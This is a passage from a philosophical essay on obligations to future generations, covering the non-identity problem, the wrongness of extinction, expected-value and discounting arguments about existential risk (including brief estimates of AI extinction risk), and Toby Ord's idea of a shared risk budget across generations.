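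He also denies that the living can count the wealth they will leave behind as compensation for the damage. He imagines a farmer, Alfred, whose leaking well waters his neighbour Benjamin's land, but who also burns waste, and the smoke damages Benjamin's crops. Benjamin gains overall, but Alfred may not treat the water as compensation for the smoke, because Benjamin never agreed to that exchange. Later generations likewise cannot agree to accept the damage in exchange for the wealth.

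A critic can reply that Davidson assumes what he needs to prove. The rules on reasonable care exist to prevent harm, and the non-identity argument is meant to show that there is no harm here. If that argument is sound, leaving later people out of the rules is not arbitrary. Davidson's better argument compares the two possible mistakes. Needless caution would reduce the consumption of the living somewhat, while mistaken indifference could ruin the health of a great many people. This is a good reason for a legislature to adopt his rule, but it doesn't explain why burying the waste was wrong.

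### Wronged by the risk itself

Kumar's explanation begins with a driver who speeds past a parent teaching a child to ride a bicycle. Like Oberdiek, he uses the contractualist test of whether anyone could reasonably reject a principle that permits the risk. A driver whose conduct fails this test wrongs the people she endangers, whether or not she hits them.

Kumar decides which principles people could reasonably reject by considering standpoints rather than particular individuals. A standpoint is a general description of someone's situation and the reasons that people in that situation typically have, such as wanting to avoid injury. The driver cannot find out the psychology of everyone on the street, and a morality that required her to would be unworkable, but she can know that pedestrians in general want to stay alive. Kumar weighs that reason, discounted by the chance of an accident, against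 drivers' reasons for going fast.

Suppose a couple risks having a child with severe birth defects unless they take a drug for six months before conceiving. They don't take it, and they have a healthy baby who carries none of the dangerous mutations. Kumar holds that this child was still in danger, because in his view a risk depends on the evidence available at the time and on a class of similar cases. Similarly, a man's chance of going bald before 50 is the proportion of men like him who do, so neither figure depends on exactly who the person is.

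The community can therefore put "people who will live in the further future" at risk without knowing who they will be, even though its choice helps determine who they are. People in that position have a strong reason to reject a principle that lets others risk cutting their lives short for a slightly higher standard of living. Kumar concludes that the policy wrongs them, even if the waste never leaks. He accepts that the victims cannot wholly regret the decision, since they do not regret existing, but he thinks they can blame the people who made it for caring so little about whoever would come later.

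Davidson had already criticised an earlier version of this approach. A teacher has duties to her students, whoever they turn out to be. But each possible student would be better off if she came to class, whereas no victim of the Risky Policy would be better off if the community had chosen differently. Kumar can reply that this difference is irrelevant, because on his account one can wrong people without making them worse off.

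A harder question is why the general description should leave out the fact that these people's existence depends on the choice. Kumar uses general descriptions because decision-makers cannot know the details of everyone's life, but the community can easily know this fact. His second reason is that existing is not among the interests that make up a standpoint, since a person must already exist to have interests. Much of his reply to the non-identity problem depends on this assumption, which also makes it hard for him to explain what would be wrong with extinction.

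### What nobody could have foreseen

Even if the living can wrong later people, they can hardly be blamed for effects that nobody could have predicted. Ekeli (2004), in *Environmental Risks, Uncertainty and Intergenerational Ethics*, sets the non-identity problem aside and asks how far this excuse extends. He starts from the view that people are responsible for an act only if they could have foreseen that it might harm others or put them at risk. Someone who takes a serious and unjustified risk is reckless if they knew of it, and negligent if they didn't know but should have.

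Ekeli thinks this excuse covers a great deal, because nobody can predict the course of science and technology. Oil may be worthless to people with cheap solar energy. But they will very probably still need food, water, clean air and protection from deadly disease. He therefore limits responsibility to what he calls critical resources, which people require to meet such physical needs. If scientifically based scenarios indicate that an activity threatens later people's ability to meet these needs, the living should give it up, make the harm less likely, or set aside resources and knowledge for dealing with it. The rule is not absolute, and Ekeli suggests that the urgent physical needs of people alive today might outweigh it.

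Nuclear waste falls well within these limits. The community needs to know only that radiation will make future people ill and that the ground may move, not what language people will speak in the year 5000. Ekeli also thinks the date of the harm is irrelevant, so unsafe storage is no more acceptable if the damage comes in several thousand years than if it comes in ten. The community gains only a somewhat higher standard of living, which is not an urgent physical need. It therefore looks reckless, though it would have had an excuse if it had buried the same material before anyone knew that radiation causes disease.

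The community might hope that doctors will have found a cure by the time of the leak. Ekeli replies that because nobody can predict future technology, it is a fallacy to assume either that a cure will exist or that it won't. Large technical remedies also tend to need political support that may never come. A weakness of his own rule is that it allows the living to leave resources and knowledge instead of making the waste safer. Taken literally, it might permit burying the waste at a poor site with good instructions, which would have to remain readable for thousands of years.

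New technologies are a harder test because, as Ian Hacking points out in work Ekeli discusses, they regularly have harmful effects that nobody predicted. People who introduce one may have good reason to expect some unforeseen harm, even if they can't say what it will be. Like Hacking, Ekeli thinks this calls for precaution, but his own rule applies only when scientists can describe what might go wrong.

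### When there are no later victims

If a gamble ends in human extinction, it is unclear whether anyone can complain on behalf of the generations who would have followed.

Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, another contractualist, thinks that nobody can be wronged by never coming to exist. In her view, extinction is wrong because of what it does to people who exist, such as killing them early or causing them pain and distress. To wrong someone is to ignore her interests, and a possible person who never exists has no interests to ignore. She adds that treating non-existence as a burden would make ordinary life impossible, because almost everything people do prevents some possible person from being born, and every one of those people could object.

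Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, reply that she considers only burdens, not benefits. They use Parfit's idea that existing can be good for someone without being better for her. The living would then have a reason to create people who would be glad to live, even though not existing is no burden to those people. Beard and Kaczmarek avoid the paralysis by denying that the claims of possible people must be equivalent to those of existing people. This also helps accommodate the common belief that couples need not have children for the children's sake, since even a couple's modest interests could outweigh a weak claim. But it leaves open how weak the claims are, and contractualists cannot easily compensate by adding billions of them together.

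Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, calls positions like Finneron-Burns's "equivalence views". On these views, the badness of extinction lies entirely in how it happens. On "further-loss views", extinction is also bad because something else of importance disappears, and on "pro-extinctionist views", the end of humanity would be good, at least in some form. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, explains why many people think the deaths alone don't account for how bad extinction would be. Billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and too soon, but other people will outlive them, and that seems to matter.

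In a thought experiment by Scheffler, everyone on Earth becomes infertile, but the people now alive live out their natural lives. On an equivalence view, the only things to regret are their grief and the hardships of growing old in a world without younger people, so there would be little to regret if they felt no grief and had machines to look after them.

In *On the survival of humanity* (2017), Johann Frick contrasts two reasons for wanting humanity to last: that it would increase the number of happy lives, and that humanity is valuable for its own sake. He favours the second. On this view, people can care about humanity in much the same way as they can want a language to survive without wanting it to have as many speakers as possible. The reason is not owed to possible people, so none of them needs to have a complaint. But it is not obvious what has to survive, and Frick leaves the question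 open. In *‘Humanity’* (2024), Finneron-Burns observes that most people do not use the word to mean simply all living humans. They seem to mean something more like a corporate body, and they often build their reasons for valuing it into the definition. What counts as humanity would matter if, for example, the last humans gradually turned themselves into something else.

In *Why Worry About Future Generations?*, Scheffler (2018) argues that people's existing attachments commit them to wanting human life to continue in conditions where it can flourish. Many activities, such as cancer research, lose much of their point if nobody will come afterwards. People also love humanity, and they value things such as singing and friendship that would disappear with it. Scheffler finds a kind of reciprocity between generations, since later people depend on the living for their existence and the living depend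 on later people for the value of much that the living do. In an extract from his earlier book that Boston Review published as *Death and the Afterlife*, he argues that humanity's imminent disappearance would threaten people's ability to value things far more than their own deaths do.

The philosopher Hilary Greaves, who reviewed the 2018 book, doubts that these reasons stand on their own. She finds it somewhat grotesque to protect later generations in order to make one's own life more meaningful when the happiness of quadrillions of people is at stake. Scheffler rejects that reading and says that people have this interest partly because future generations already matter to them. Greaves then asks why they matter. If they matter only because people happen to care about them, Scheffler has described an attitude without justifying it. If they matter because their lives are valuable, he has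 returned to the broadly utilitarian account he wanted to replace. Her objection largely doesn't affect his point about motivation. In *Meaning and Value Across the Generations*, Scheffler (2025) argues that a sense of duty may not be enough to make people act against threats such as nuclear proliferation, and that their other attachments can help.

None of these accounts explains what is wrong with an extinction risk that never leads to extinction. Catriona McKinnon, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia summarises, thinks that people who create or speed up a means of extinction undermine human security, which people need over time to live worthwhile lives. On her view, the gamble is objectionable from the start, whatever its outcome.

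### Two gambles

Suppose a generation can become somewhat richer by taking either of two gambles. One carries a 1 per cent chance of a leak in the year 5000 that would kill thousands of people at the age of 40. The other carries a 1 per cent chance of making everyone now alive painlessly infertile.

| Account | The leak | Infertility |
|---|---|---|
| Parfit's impersonal comparison | Worse, because other people would have lived longer | Worse, if additional good lives make an outcome better |
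| Rights and thresholds | Violates rights if dying at 40 is below the minimum | Violates no right of later people, who never exist |
| Davidson | Governments must take reasonable care | The rules on harm protect only people who will exist |
| Kumar | Wrongs later people even if nothing leaks | Later people have no interest in existing for it to threaten |
| Ekeli | Reckless, because the danger is foreseeable | Leaves no later person's physical needs unmet |
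| Finneron-Burns | Can count against it, because the victims will exist | Wrong only for its effects on people who exist |
| Frick and Scheffler | Humanity survives, though Scheffler also wants it to flourish | A strong reason against, which is not owed to possible people |

Kumar's account has an odd consequence if both gambles turn out well. People in the year 5000 could blame their ancestors for risking a leak that never happened, but they could not complain on their own behalf about the infertility gamble, which might have prevented them from existing.

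Most real extinction risks are risks of both killing people and preventing others from being born. If a decision made today led to a war or an engineered disease that caused extinction in 2300, the people killed would be future people too. On Kumar's account, today's decision-makers could wrong those victims, but the people who might have been born after 2300 would have no complaint.

Kumar's account of the leak is compatible with Frick's account of extinction, since one concerns what people owe to each other and the other concerns the value of humanity. But Kumar also thinks that obligations owed to people normally take priority over other reasons. On the combined view, the infertility gamble could therefore be easier to justify than the leak, even though the gamble might end human history and the leak would kill a few thousand people. Anyone who finds this ranking absurd must either reject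 that priority or accept that the loss of all later generations can be great enough to override it.

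## How much should the loss of the whole future count?

Whether the loss of all later generations can outweigh what people owe one another depends on how large that loss is. Parfit thought most people underestimate it. At the end of *Reasons and Persons* he compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Everyone agrees that each outcome is worse than the one before. Parfit expected most people to see the greater difference between peace and the 99 per cent war, but he thought the difference between that war and extinction was far greater.

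If deaths were all that mattered, the majority would be right, because in a world of eight billion people the 99 per cent war would kill 7.92 billion and extinction would kill another 80 million. Parfit's ranking depends on what the survivors and their descendants could do. Civilisation is a few thousand years old and the Earth may stay habitable for another billion, so survivors who rebuilt could have almost all of human history ahead of them. Extinction would also end science, art and philosophy, so people who care about more than the number of happy lives can agree with him. Someone who thinks, like Finneron-Burns, that extinction is bad only for the people it affects would side with the majority, as would someone who expects the survivors to die out within a few generations anyway.

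### Eight thousand lives or ten billion

Parfit compares outcomes, but people who impose risks choose between chances of outcomes. The usual method is to calculate the expected loss. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, does this for GPT-5, a language model that OpenAI was about to release. If the release had a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people alive, the expected number of deaths would be 8,000, which he considers a lot of deaths for a single technical product.

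The figure is much larger if future people count. In a scenario Bostrom considers conservative, a billion people at a time live on Earth for another billion years. If each person lives for a hundred years, that is a billion lives in each of ten million centuries, or 10^16 lives in total. A one-in-a-million chance of losing them is an expected loss of ten billion lives, which is more than the 7.92 billion deaths in Parfit's 99 per cent war. By this reckoning, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction is worse than the certainty of that war, provided the survivors recover completely.

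Nearly all of the ten billion are people who would never be born, so the sum treats a missing life as equivalent to a death. The impersonal view allows this, but most accounts of how the living can wrong later people do not. The figure of 8,000 expected deaths doesn't depend on whether the two are equivalent.

### Safety before speed

The future could be far larger than 10^16 lives if people settle other stars. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) argues that delaying settlement wastes energy that could have supported happy lives. He estimates that the Virgo Supercluster, the region of galaxies around our own, contains about 10^13 stars. If each could support ten billion people, more than ten trillion potential lives would be lost for every second of delay. If computers could run human minds, the loss would be about 10^29 potential lives per second.

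Bostrom tells utilitarians to "Minimize existential risk!" rather than develop technology as fast as possible, even though this argument seems to favour speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, and people today could speed up or delay settlement by a few decades at most. If the stars remain usable for a billion years, a delay of ten million years wastes 1 per cent of that time. A one-percentage-point risk of extinction wastes 1 per cent of the future's expected value. Bostrom therefore considers a one-point reduction in existential risk worth a delay of more than ten million years.

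The argument works whether people value only pleasure or also friendship, knowledge or noble character, as long as they think more of these is always better, no matter when they exist. But it requires adding up the value of lives that might never exist. On the person-affecting version that Bostrom considers, extinction would cut about 40 years from the life of each person alive, a disaster but one on the scale of world poverty or disease. If some living people might survive long enough to enjoy the new technology, they also have a reason to want it soon. Delay means that more of them die of old age first, so for them safety no longer automatically comes before speed.

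### Discounting later lives

Governments often discount future costs and benefits by several per cent a year. Some of the reasons are uncontroversial, for example that later people may be richer and so gain less from an extra dollar. A more controversial reason is *pure time preference*, which gives a benefit or harm less weight merely because it comes later.

Even at a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, one death today outweighs about seven trillion deaths in the year 5000. The thousands of people whom Parfit's buried waste might kill by then would count for practically nothing, even if the leak were certain. Many philosophers see no reason why deaths should count for less because of their date. Mogensen has examined a defence of discounting based on partiality, the idea that people may care more about those close to them. This might justify favouring one's grandchildren over strangers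 in the year 3000. It is less clear why partiality would justify favouring strangers in the year 3000 over strangers in the year 4000, which a constant discount rate also does.

Bostrom thinks his argument can tolerate some discounting, but a constant rate would greatly weaken it. At only 0.1 per cent a year, a ten-year delay reduces the value of the future by about 1 per cent. Reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would then be worth about ten years of delay instead of ten million.

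A better reason to discount is that nobody may be there to benefit. The Stern Review, a report on the economics of climate change for the British government, allowed for a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction each year. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a post on the EA Forum, calculates that at that rate humanity has about a 90 per cent chance of surviving a century, which seems plausible, but less than 1 chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000 years. The post argues that the second figure is much too low, partly because nobody knows the true rate. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks Stern's rate is at least ten times too high. Suppose Stern's rate and a rate ten times lower are equally likely to be right. At the lower rate, the chance of surviving 10,000 years is about 37 per cent, so the overall chance is about 18 per cent. Averaging the two rates first would give only 0.4 per cent. Over long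 periods, the overall chance depends mostly on the lower rate, because humanity is very unlikely to survive at the higher one.

### Tiny chances of enormous losses

Even without discounting, Häggström hesitates to rely on his own calculation because it multiplies a very small probability by a very large loss. Blaise Pascal reasoned in the same way when he argued that even a small chance of infinite reward is enough reason to believe in God. Häggström thinks 8,000 expected deaths deserve very serious weight, but he won't call the risk forbidden on that basis alone.

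He uses the example of crossing a street to show how badly such sums can go wrong. Crossing could start a chain of events that ends in global catastrophe, and he thinks the chance of this is greater than 1 in 10^30. On Bostrom's largest estimates of the future population, even this chance would mean an expected loss of trillions of lives. Nobody should stay indoors for that reason. One explanation is that staying indoors might also start such a chain, and there is no way to tell which is more likely to do so. This explanation doesn't apply to risks with a known mechanism, such as a new pathogen that could escape from a laboratory.

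Another response is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. Thorstad lists several proposed thresholds in *Epistemics (Part 10)*, a December 2025 blog post. The Marquis de Condorcet put the threshold at about 1 in 100,000, Émile Borel at 1 in a million, and the contemporary philosopher Bradley Monton at 1 in 2,000 trillion. Häggström's imagined risk is below Condorcet's threshold, equal to Borel's, and far above Monton's. Thorstad quotes Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who point out that cyclists reasonably wear a helmet to reduce a one-in-a-million risk of dying on a 35-mile ride. If a risk that small is worth taking seriously when one life is at stake, it would be odd to ignore it when eight billion are.

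In recent years Häggström has come to see future generations as "an impractical detour" when arguing about AI. He puts the present risk of extinction from AI in double-digit percentages, which is high enough that the danger to people alive now justifies caution by itself. The size of the future matters more when the risk is very small or when people alive now stand to gain a great deal.

### What a dangerous future is worth

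The figure of 10^16 lives assumes that humanity, if it avoids this one catastrophe, will last for a billion years. Thorstad examines this kind of assumption in *High risk, low reward*, using a model that he takes from Toby Ord. Every century of human existence has the same value *v*, every century has the same extinction risk *r*, and nothing of value follows extinction. The chance of surviving *n* centuries is (1 − *r*)^*n*, so the expected value of the future is

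*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

Thorstad sets *r* at 20 per cent, which is close to some well-known estimates for this century, including Ord's 1 in 6. The series is then 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 and so on, which adds up to 4, so a future that could have lasted for millions of centuries is worth only four centuries. At a risk of 0.1 per cent, it would be worth 999.

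Now suppose people can cut this century's risk by a fraction *f*, without affecting later risks. The chance of surviving the century rises by *fr*. Those who survive get the value of this century and of everything after it, which is *v* + *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, or simply *v*/*r*. The gain is

*fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*.

If *r* is 20 per cent, cutting the risk by a tenth raises the chance of survival from 80 to 82 per cent. Survival is worth five centuries, so the gain is 0.02 × 5, or a tenth of a century. If *r* is 2 per cent, the same proportional cut raises the chance of survival by only 0.2 percentage points, but survival is worth fifty centuries, so the gain is again a tenth of a century. A higher risk means there is more danger to remove but less future to save, and the two effects cancel exactly. Removing this century's risk altogether is worth only one extra century.

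The same reasoning gives the expected loss from imposing a risk. Adding one percentage point to this century's risk reduces the expected value of the future by 0.01 × *v*/*r*. If every century already carries a 20 per cent risk, the loss is equivalent to a twentieth of a century, or five years of human existence. If every century carries a 0.1 per cent risk, it is equivalent to ten centuries. So the more reckless people expect later generations to be, the less harmful their own recklessness appears. The arithmetic is correct, but it would be a poor excuse to give the people endangered, who could reasonably ask why other generations' carelessness makes it acceptable to risk their lives.

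Thorstad tests whether more generous assumptions change the result, keeping the risk at 20 per cent and the cut at a tenth. If the value of a century grows in proportion to the number of centuries that have passed, the gain is half of the present century's value. If it grows with the square of that number, the gain is 4.5 times the present century's value. Cutting the risk by a tenth in every future century, with no growth in value, gains five-ninths of the present century's value. Growth has a much larger effect when the risk is low. If value grows with the square and the risk is 0.2 per cent, the gain is nearly 50,000 times the present century's value.

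### Why later risk has to fall

The future can be enormously valuable despite a high risk today if the risk later falls. Thorstad illustrates this with someone who has a 20 per cent chance of dying on each day of a weekend but will probably live a long and happy life if she survives it. Her chance of survival is 64 per cent, and it makes sense for her to spend a great deal on improving it. If the danger instead lasted a year, she would almost certainly die whatever she did on the first day, and would do better to enjoy the time she had.

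For humanity, suppose the risk is *r* for *N* centuries and then falls permanently to a lower level. Most of the benefit of cutting this century's risk now comes from the better chance of reaching the safe period, which is

*fr*(1 − *r*)^(*N* − 1) × the value of a safe future.

This is large only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. With *r* at 20 per cent, Thorstad gets the following values, in centuries of human existence, for cutting this century's risk by a tenth.

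| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3 | 0.1 |

The hypothesis that risk will fall in this way is called the time of perils hypothesis. Someone who thinks that the risk is high now and that preventing extinction is astronomically valuable must accept an optimistic version of it. Thorstad doubts that growing wisdom, richer societies' spending on safety or the settlement of space will reduce the risk quickly enough. He leaves aside the possibility that AI will do so.

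### Smaller estimates of the future

In his paper on the three mistakes, Thorstad applies similar reasoning to published estimates. One mistake is to reason from cumulative risk alone. Bostrom does this when he values reducing that risk by one-millionth of a percentage point at a hundred million lives (10^16 × 10^−8). But for humanity to have even a 10^−8 chance of lasting the full billion years, the risk per century would have to be below about two in a million.

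Another mistake is to ignore background risk, the chance that something else will cause extinction. The biosecurity researchers Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie considered spending $250 billion to cut the risk of biological extinction by 1 per cent. On their most favourable model, this costs between 12.5 cents and $5 for each year of life saved. When Thorstad adds a total extinction risk of 20 per cent per century, the cost rises to between $50 and $200. If the spending reduces only this century's biological risk, the cost rises further, to between $250 and $1,000. He estimates that the best global health charities save a year of life for about $100.

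The last mistake is to assume that humanity will fill whatever space it has. Birth rates have fallen below replacement level in most developed countries. Mike Geruso and Dean Spears, whose work Thorstad cites, project that if birth rates settle at 1.66 children per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, even without a catastrophe. The projection extends a recent trend over many centuries, and Thorstad accepts that it may be wrong. Still, it is evidence about how many people are likely to live, whereas Bostrom's figure is an estimate of how many the Earth could support.

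These corrections greatly change Häggström's sum.

| Lives counted | Number | Expected loss from a one-in-a-million risk |
|---|---|---|
| People alive now | 8 billion | 8,000 |
| Bostrom's future, with no other risks | 10^16 | 10 billion |
| The same, with a 0.1% risk every century | About 10^12 | 1 million |
| The same, with a 20% risk every century | 4 billion | 4,000 |
| Geruso and Spears's upper projection | 30 billion | 30,000 |

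With a 20 per cent risk in every century, the whole future counts for less than the people now alive, partly because Bostrom's scenario has only a billion people at a time. Assuming ten billion instead would raise the expected loss to 40,000 lives, still a tiny fraction of the original estimate of ten billion.

### How probable is a safe future?

The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell replies that casting doubt on the time of perils isn't enough to establish Thorstad's conclusion, because even a 1 per cent chance of extremely high stakes makes the stakes high in expectation. We can check this against Thorstad's table. If the danger lasts two centuries and the later risk is 0.01 per cent, cutting today's risk by a tenth is worth 160 centuries. A 1 per cent chance of that scenario adds 1.6 centuries to the expected value, sixteen times the value on the simple model. But if the danger lasts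 twenty centuries, a 1 per cent chance adds only 0.03 centuries.

In *Epistemics (Part 10)*, Thorstad calls this move the "nontrivial probability gambit". He objects that his critics offer little evidence for their 1 per cent probability. The hypothesis combines several strong claims: the risk is very high now, it will fall by a factor of 10,000 or more within a few centuries, and it will then stay low for perhaps a million years. He thinks the default probability of such a combination is tiny. He compares it to the "time of carols", a future in which everyone is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols for ever, which nobody should plan for even though the stakes would be enormous.

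Yetter-Chappell replies that the time of carols is far less credible than a safer future, and that he was making a point about how expected value works. Yetter-Chappell is right about the logic. Thorstad's original paper called the arguments for the time of perils inconclusive, but a hypothesis can deserve considerable weight even when the arguments for it are inconclusive. People also have an obvious motive to make the world safer, and none to bring about the time of carols. But Thorstad is right that the 1 per cent probability needs an argument. In the most favourable case in his table, if the probability of a safe future is below about 1 in 1,600, that possibility adds less than the simple model's tenth of a century.

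He also warns against repeating the move, as its defenders do when they assign a modest probability to a safe future, another to a huge population, and another to the theory that tiny chances should count in full. Eight independent assumptions with a 1 per cent chance each have a joint probability of 1 in 10^16. At that probability, Bostrom's 10^16 lives amount to one expected life. The largest estimate in this debate, 10^52 lives, would still leave 10^36 expected lives, but the probability is below even Monton's threshold, so the argument would require a willingness to act on almost any probability, however small.

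*Extinction risk and longtermism* suggests a much higher probability, 5 or 10 per cent, that something will secure humanity's long-term survival. It argues that some dangers, such as the first superintelligent AI, may be transition risks, and that others may turn out not to exist. A benevolent AI or settlements in space might also protect humanity permanently. When a reader asked why 5 per cent and not 0.5 or 50, the author replied that it was a subjective judgement. In Thorstad's most favourable case, cutting today's risk by a tenth would be worth about 0.8 centuries if the probability were 0.5 per cent, 8 centuries if it were 5 per cent, and 80 if it were 50 per cent.

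## What does long-run survival require of each generation?

A very long future requires a very low risk of extinction in almost every century, and no generation can achieve that alone. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord concludes that all generations have to share a limited budget of risk. If he is right, people alive today may have to refuse some gambles even when the likely benefit to themselves is large.

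A constant risk of extinction, however small, leads to extinction in the end. Even if the risk is only one in a million per century, the chance of surviving ten million centuries, about as long as the Earth may stay habitable, is about 1 in 22,000.

Surviving for ever is possible only if the hazard rates of all centuries add up to a finite total. The chance of surviving a century with hazard rate *r* is 1 − *r*, which is at most e^(−*r*). The chance of surviving every century is the product of these chances, so it is at most e^(−*T*), where *T* is the total of the hazard rates. If *T* is infinite, this chance is zero. If *T* is finite and no single century makes extinction certain, there is some chance of reaching a point after which the remaining hazard rates add up to less than 100 per cent. The chance of at least one later catastrophe cannot exceed that sum, so people who get that far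 have some chance of lasting for ever.

Even if the risk of extinction falls every century, it may not fall fast enough to allow survival for ever. Suppose the risk is 1 per cent in the first century, half of 1 per cent in the second, a third of 1 per cent in the third, and so on. The sum of these risks grows without limit, so extinction is certain eventually. If the risk is instead 1 per cent divided by the square of the century's number, the sum is about 1.6 per cent, and the chance of surviving for ever is about 98.4 per cent. But "for ever" is a poor standard for practical decisions, because even in the first case extinction would not become more likely than not for about 10^30 centuries, long after the last stars have probably burned out.

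### Existential security

Ord estimates that the risk of existential catastrophe was about 1 in 100 in the twentieth century and is about 1 in 6 in this one. He expects it to rise further if humanity's power keeps growing faster than its wisdom. At 1 in 6 per century, humanity would probably suffer such a catastrophe within four centuries. Ord calls this "an unsustainable level of risk" and infers that the present period will be short, because people will either reduce the risk or destroy themselves.

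His aim is *existential security*, a condition in which existential risk is low and stays low. Reaching it involves escaping the immediate dangers and building safeguards against later ones. He asks for *existential sustainability*, which means keeping the total risk over humanity's whole future small. He considers zero risk impossible and thinks that trying to achieve it could do harm. He compares the tolerable total to a "non-renewable resource" that the generations must divide among themselves.

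Ord illustrates this with two possible futures that both begin with a risk of 1 per cent per century. In one, the risk stays at 1 per cent, and humanity lasts 100 centuries on average, which is only 5 per cent of the time our species has already survived. In the other, the risk falls by a tenth each century, from 1 per cent to 0.9 per cent, then to 0.81 per cent and so on. These rates add up to 10 per cent, and the chance that no existential catastrophe ever happens is about 90.46 per cent.

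| Century | Falling risk in that century | Chance of surviving so far, constant 1% risk | Chance of surviving so far, falling risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1% | 99% | 99% |
| 10th | 0.39% | 90.4% | 93.7% |
| 100th | 0.00003% | 36.6% | 90.5% |
| 1,000th | Practically zero | 0.004% | 90.5% |

People in the first century run the same risk in both futures, so the whole difference depends on what their successors do.

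The falling sequence soon becomes very demanding. In a 2020 Future of Life Institute podcast about his book *The Precipice*, Ord says that the risk from natural causes must be below about 1 in 1,000 per century, because humans could hardly have survived for 2,000 centuries otherwise. The sequence requires the total risk from all causes to be below that figure by its 23rd century and below one in a million by its 89th. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, an article on the safety of a particle collider, estimates that the chance of an asteroid 10 kilometres wide hitting the Earth is also roughly one in a million per century, so people would need to be able to deflect asteroids by then. Giving up advanced technology would not make humanity safe, because without technology, Ord says, the accumulated risk of natural disasters would doom it.

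He also gives reasons to think the risk could keep falling without ever-greater effort. Better institutions, or a better understanding of the dangers, can protect people for many centuries. The number of dangerous technologies left to invent may also be limited, so that new ones eventually stop appearing.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) includes a less hopeful model of a world run by advanced AI where nobody works to reduce existential risk. The hazard rate depends on the logarithm of consumption, so when consumption grows exponentially, the hazard rate rises by the same amount in each period. Extinction eventually becomes certain, and faster growth brings it sooner. If the risk were 0.1 per cent in the first century, 0.2 per cent in the second and so on, humanity would be more likely extinct than alive after 37 centuries. At a constant 0.1 per cent, that would take 693 centuries. But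 Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) point out in *Existential Risk and Growth* that ending growth isn't safe either if a risky technology already exists.

### From arithmetic to obligation

Ord uses the idea of sustainability mainly to argue that people should reduce existential risk. The idea can also support an argument about which gambles a generation may take.

1. *Mathematical:* The chance of surviving any series of centuries is at most e^(−*T*), where *T* is the total of their hazard rates.
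2. *Mathematical:* A 90 per cent chance of survival therefore requires a total of no more than about 10.5 per cent, however many centuries it covers.
3. *Mathematical:* No century's risk can be less than zero, so later caution cannot cancel a large risk taken earlier.
4. *Empirical:* Humanity could last for many thousands of centuries if people keep the total this low, and they are able to do so.
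5. *Moral:* Each generation ought to do its part to make it likely that humanity lasts that long.
6. *Moral:* Doing its part includes taking no more than a fair share of the total risk.
7. So a generation acts wrongly if it takes a gamble that exceeds its fair share, even if the gamble is in the interest of everyone alive.

Ord argues that humanity could have a long future, that we have a duty to protect it, and that a strict budget is needed, but the premise about fair shares and the conclusion about wrongful gambles are reconstructions. He might not welcome them as a guide to policy, because in the Future of Life Institute interview he advises against trying to slow technological progress. He expects that countries that held back would be overtaken by others, and he thinks the few people who worry about these risks would only annoy those they need to persuade by calling for a slowdown.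 These are objections to a tactic, and he adds that a better coordinated humanity could be more careful. His remarks about environmentalism come closer to a limit on gambles. He praises the idea that people should not make irrevocable changes that could damage the entire future for passing benefits, though this leaves open what they may risk for lasting ones.

Ord supports the duty partly by treating humanity as a single agent. If humanity lasts as long as a typical species, about a million years, it is now in its adolescence. A government that plans no further than the next two elections is like a teenager who thinks only about the next eight hours. The comparison makes the imprudence vivid, but like talk of humanity gambling with its own future, it obscures the fact that one generation's imprudence endangers other people. Ord's appeal to inheritance avoids this problem. About 10,000 generations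 have passed on their knowledge and wealth, and the living would fail both their ancestors and their successors if they were the first not to do so. This is a good reason to preserve humanity, although the example of earlier generations is less impressive than it suggests, since people could not have ended human life before nuclear weapons.

### One generation takes a 10 per cent gamble

If humanity aims for a 90 per cent chance of lasting and one generation runs a 10 per cent risk of extinction, all later generations would have to run no risk. If they followed Ord's falling sequence instead, the overall chance of survival would be about 81 per cent. Thorstad gives a similar example in which the aim is an average risk of one in a million per century. If one generation runs a 1 in 10 risk, at least 100,000 later generations would have to run no risk to bring the average back down.

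Thorstad doubts that later generations would cooperate even on easier terms. Keeping the risk very low may require large sacrifices, while each generation bears only a tiny part of the loss from extinction. People are impatient and not very altruistic, and no generation can punish those that come after it. He also asks what means the living may use to bind later people to an agreement those people had no say in.

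If the gamble goes well, the survivors seem to have little reason to count any of the budget as used. Ord estimated the risk for the twentieth century at 1 per cent, but the chance that humanity went extinct in that century is now zero. The survivors of a 10 per cent gamble likewise face only the risks still ahead of them. They could reasonably aim for a 90 per cent chance of long-run survival from then on, which would give them a new budget of about 10 per cent. If people in every century reasoned this way and used their whole budget within that century, the risk would be 10 per cent per century, and humanity would last ten centuries on average.

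The comparison with a non-renewable resource is therefore misleading in one respect. A risk that people have survived, unlike oil that they have burned, does not reduce what is left for their successors. A risk budget makes sense as a plan for the risks still to come, but it cannot require survivors to make up for the risks their ancestors took. Each generation's reason for restraint has to be what it owes to the people after it. In Ord's falling sequence, each generation leaves better prospects than it inherited. The chance of lasting for ever is 90.5 per cent at the start and 91.4 per cent for those who survive the first century.

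### Dividing the budget

Ord wants the generations to divide the budget "with great care" but offers no rule. The simplest rule would give every century an equal share. This works only if the future is finite, because any fixed risk repeated for ever adds up without limit. In a finite future, the risk must become very low but need not keep falling. For example, a constant risk of 1 in 100 trillion per year adds up to only about 1 per cent over a trillion years.

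For a 90 per cent chance of survival, the equal shares would be as follows. Ord mentions the finite time spans in the Future of Life Institute interview.

| Length of the future | Largest constant risk per century |
|---|---|
| 1 million years, as for a typical species | 1 in 95,000 |
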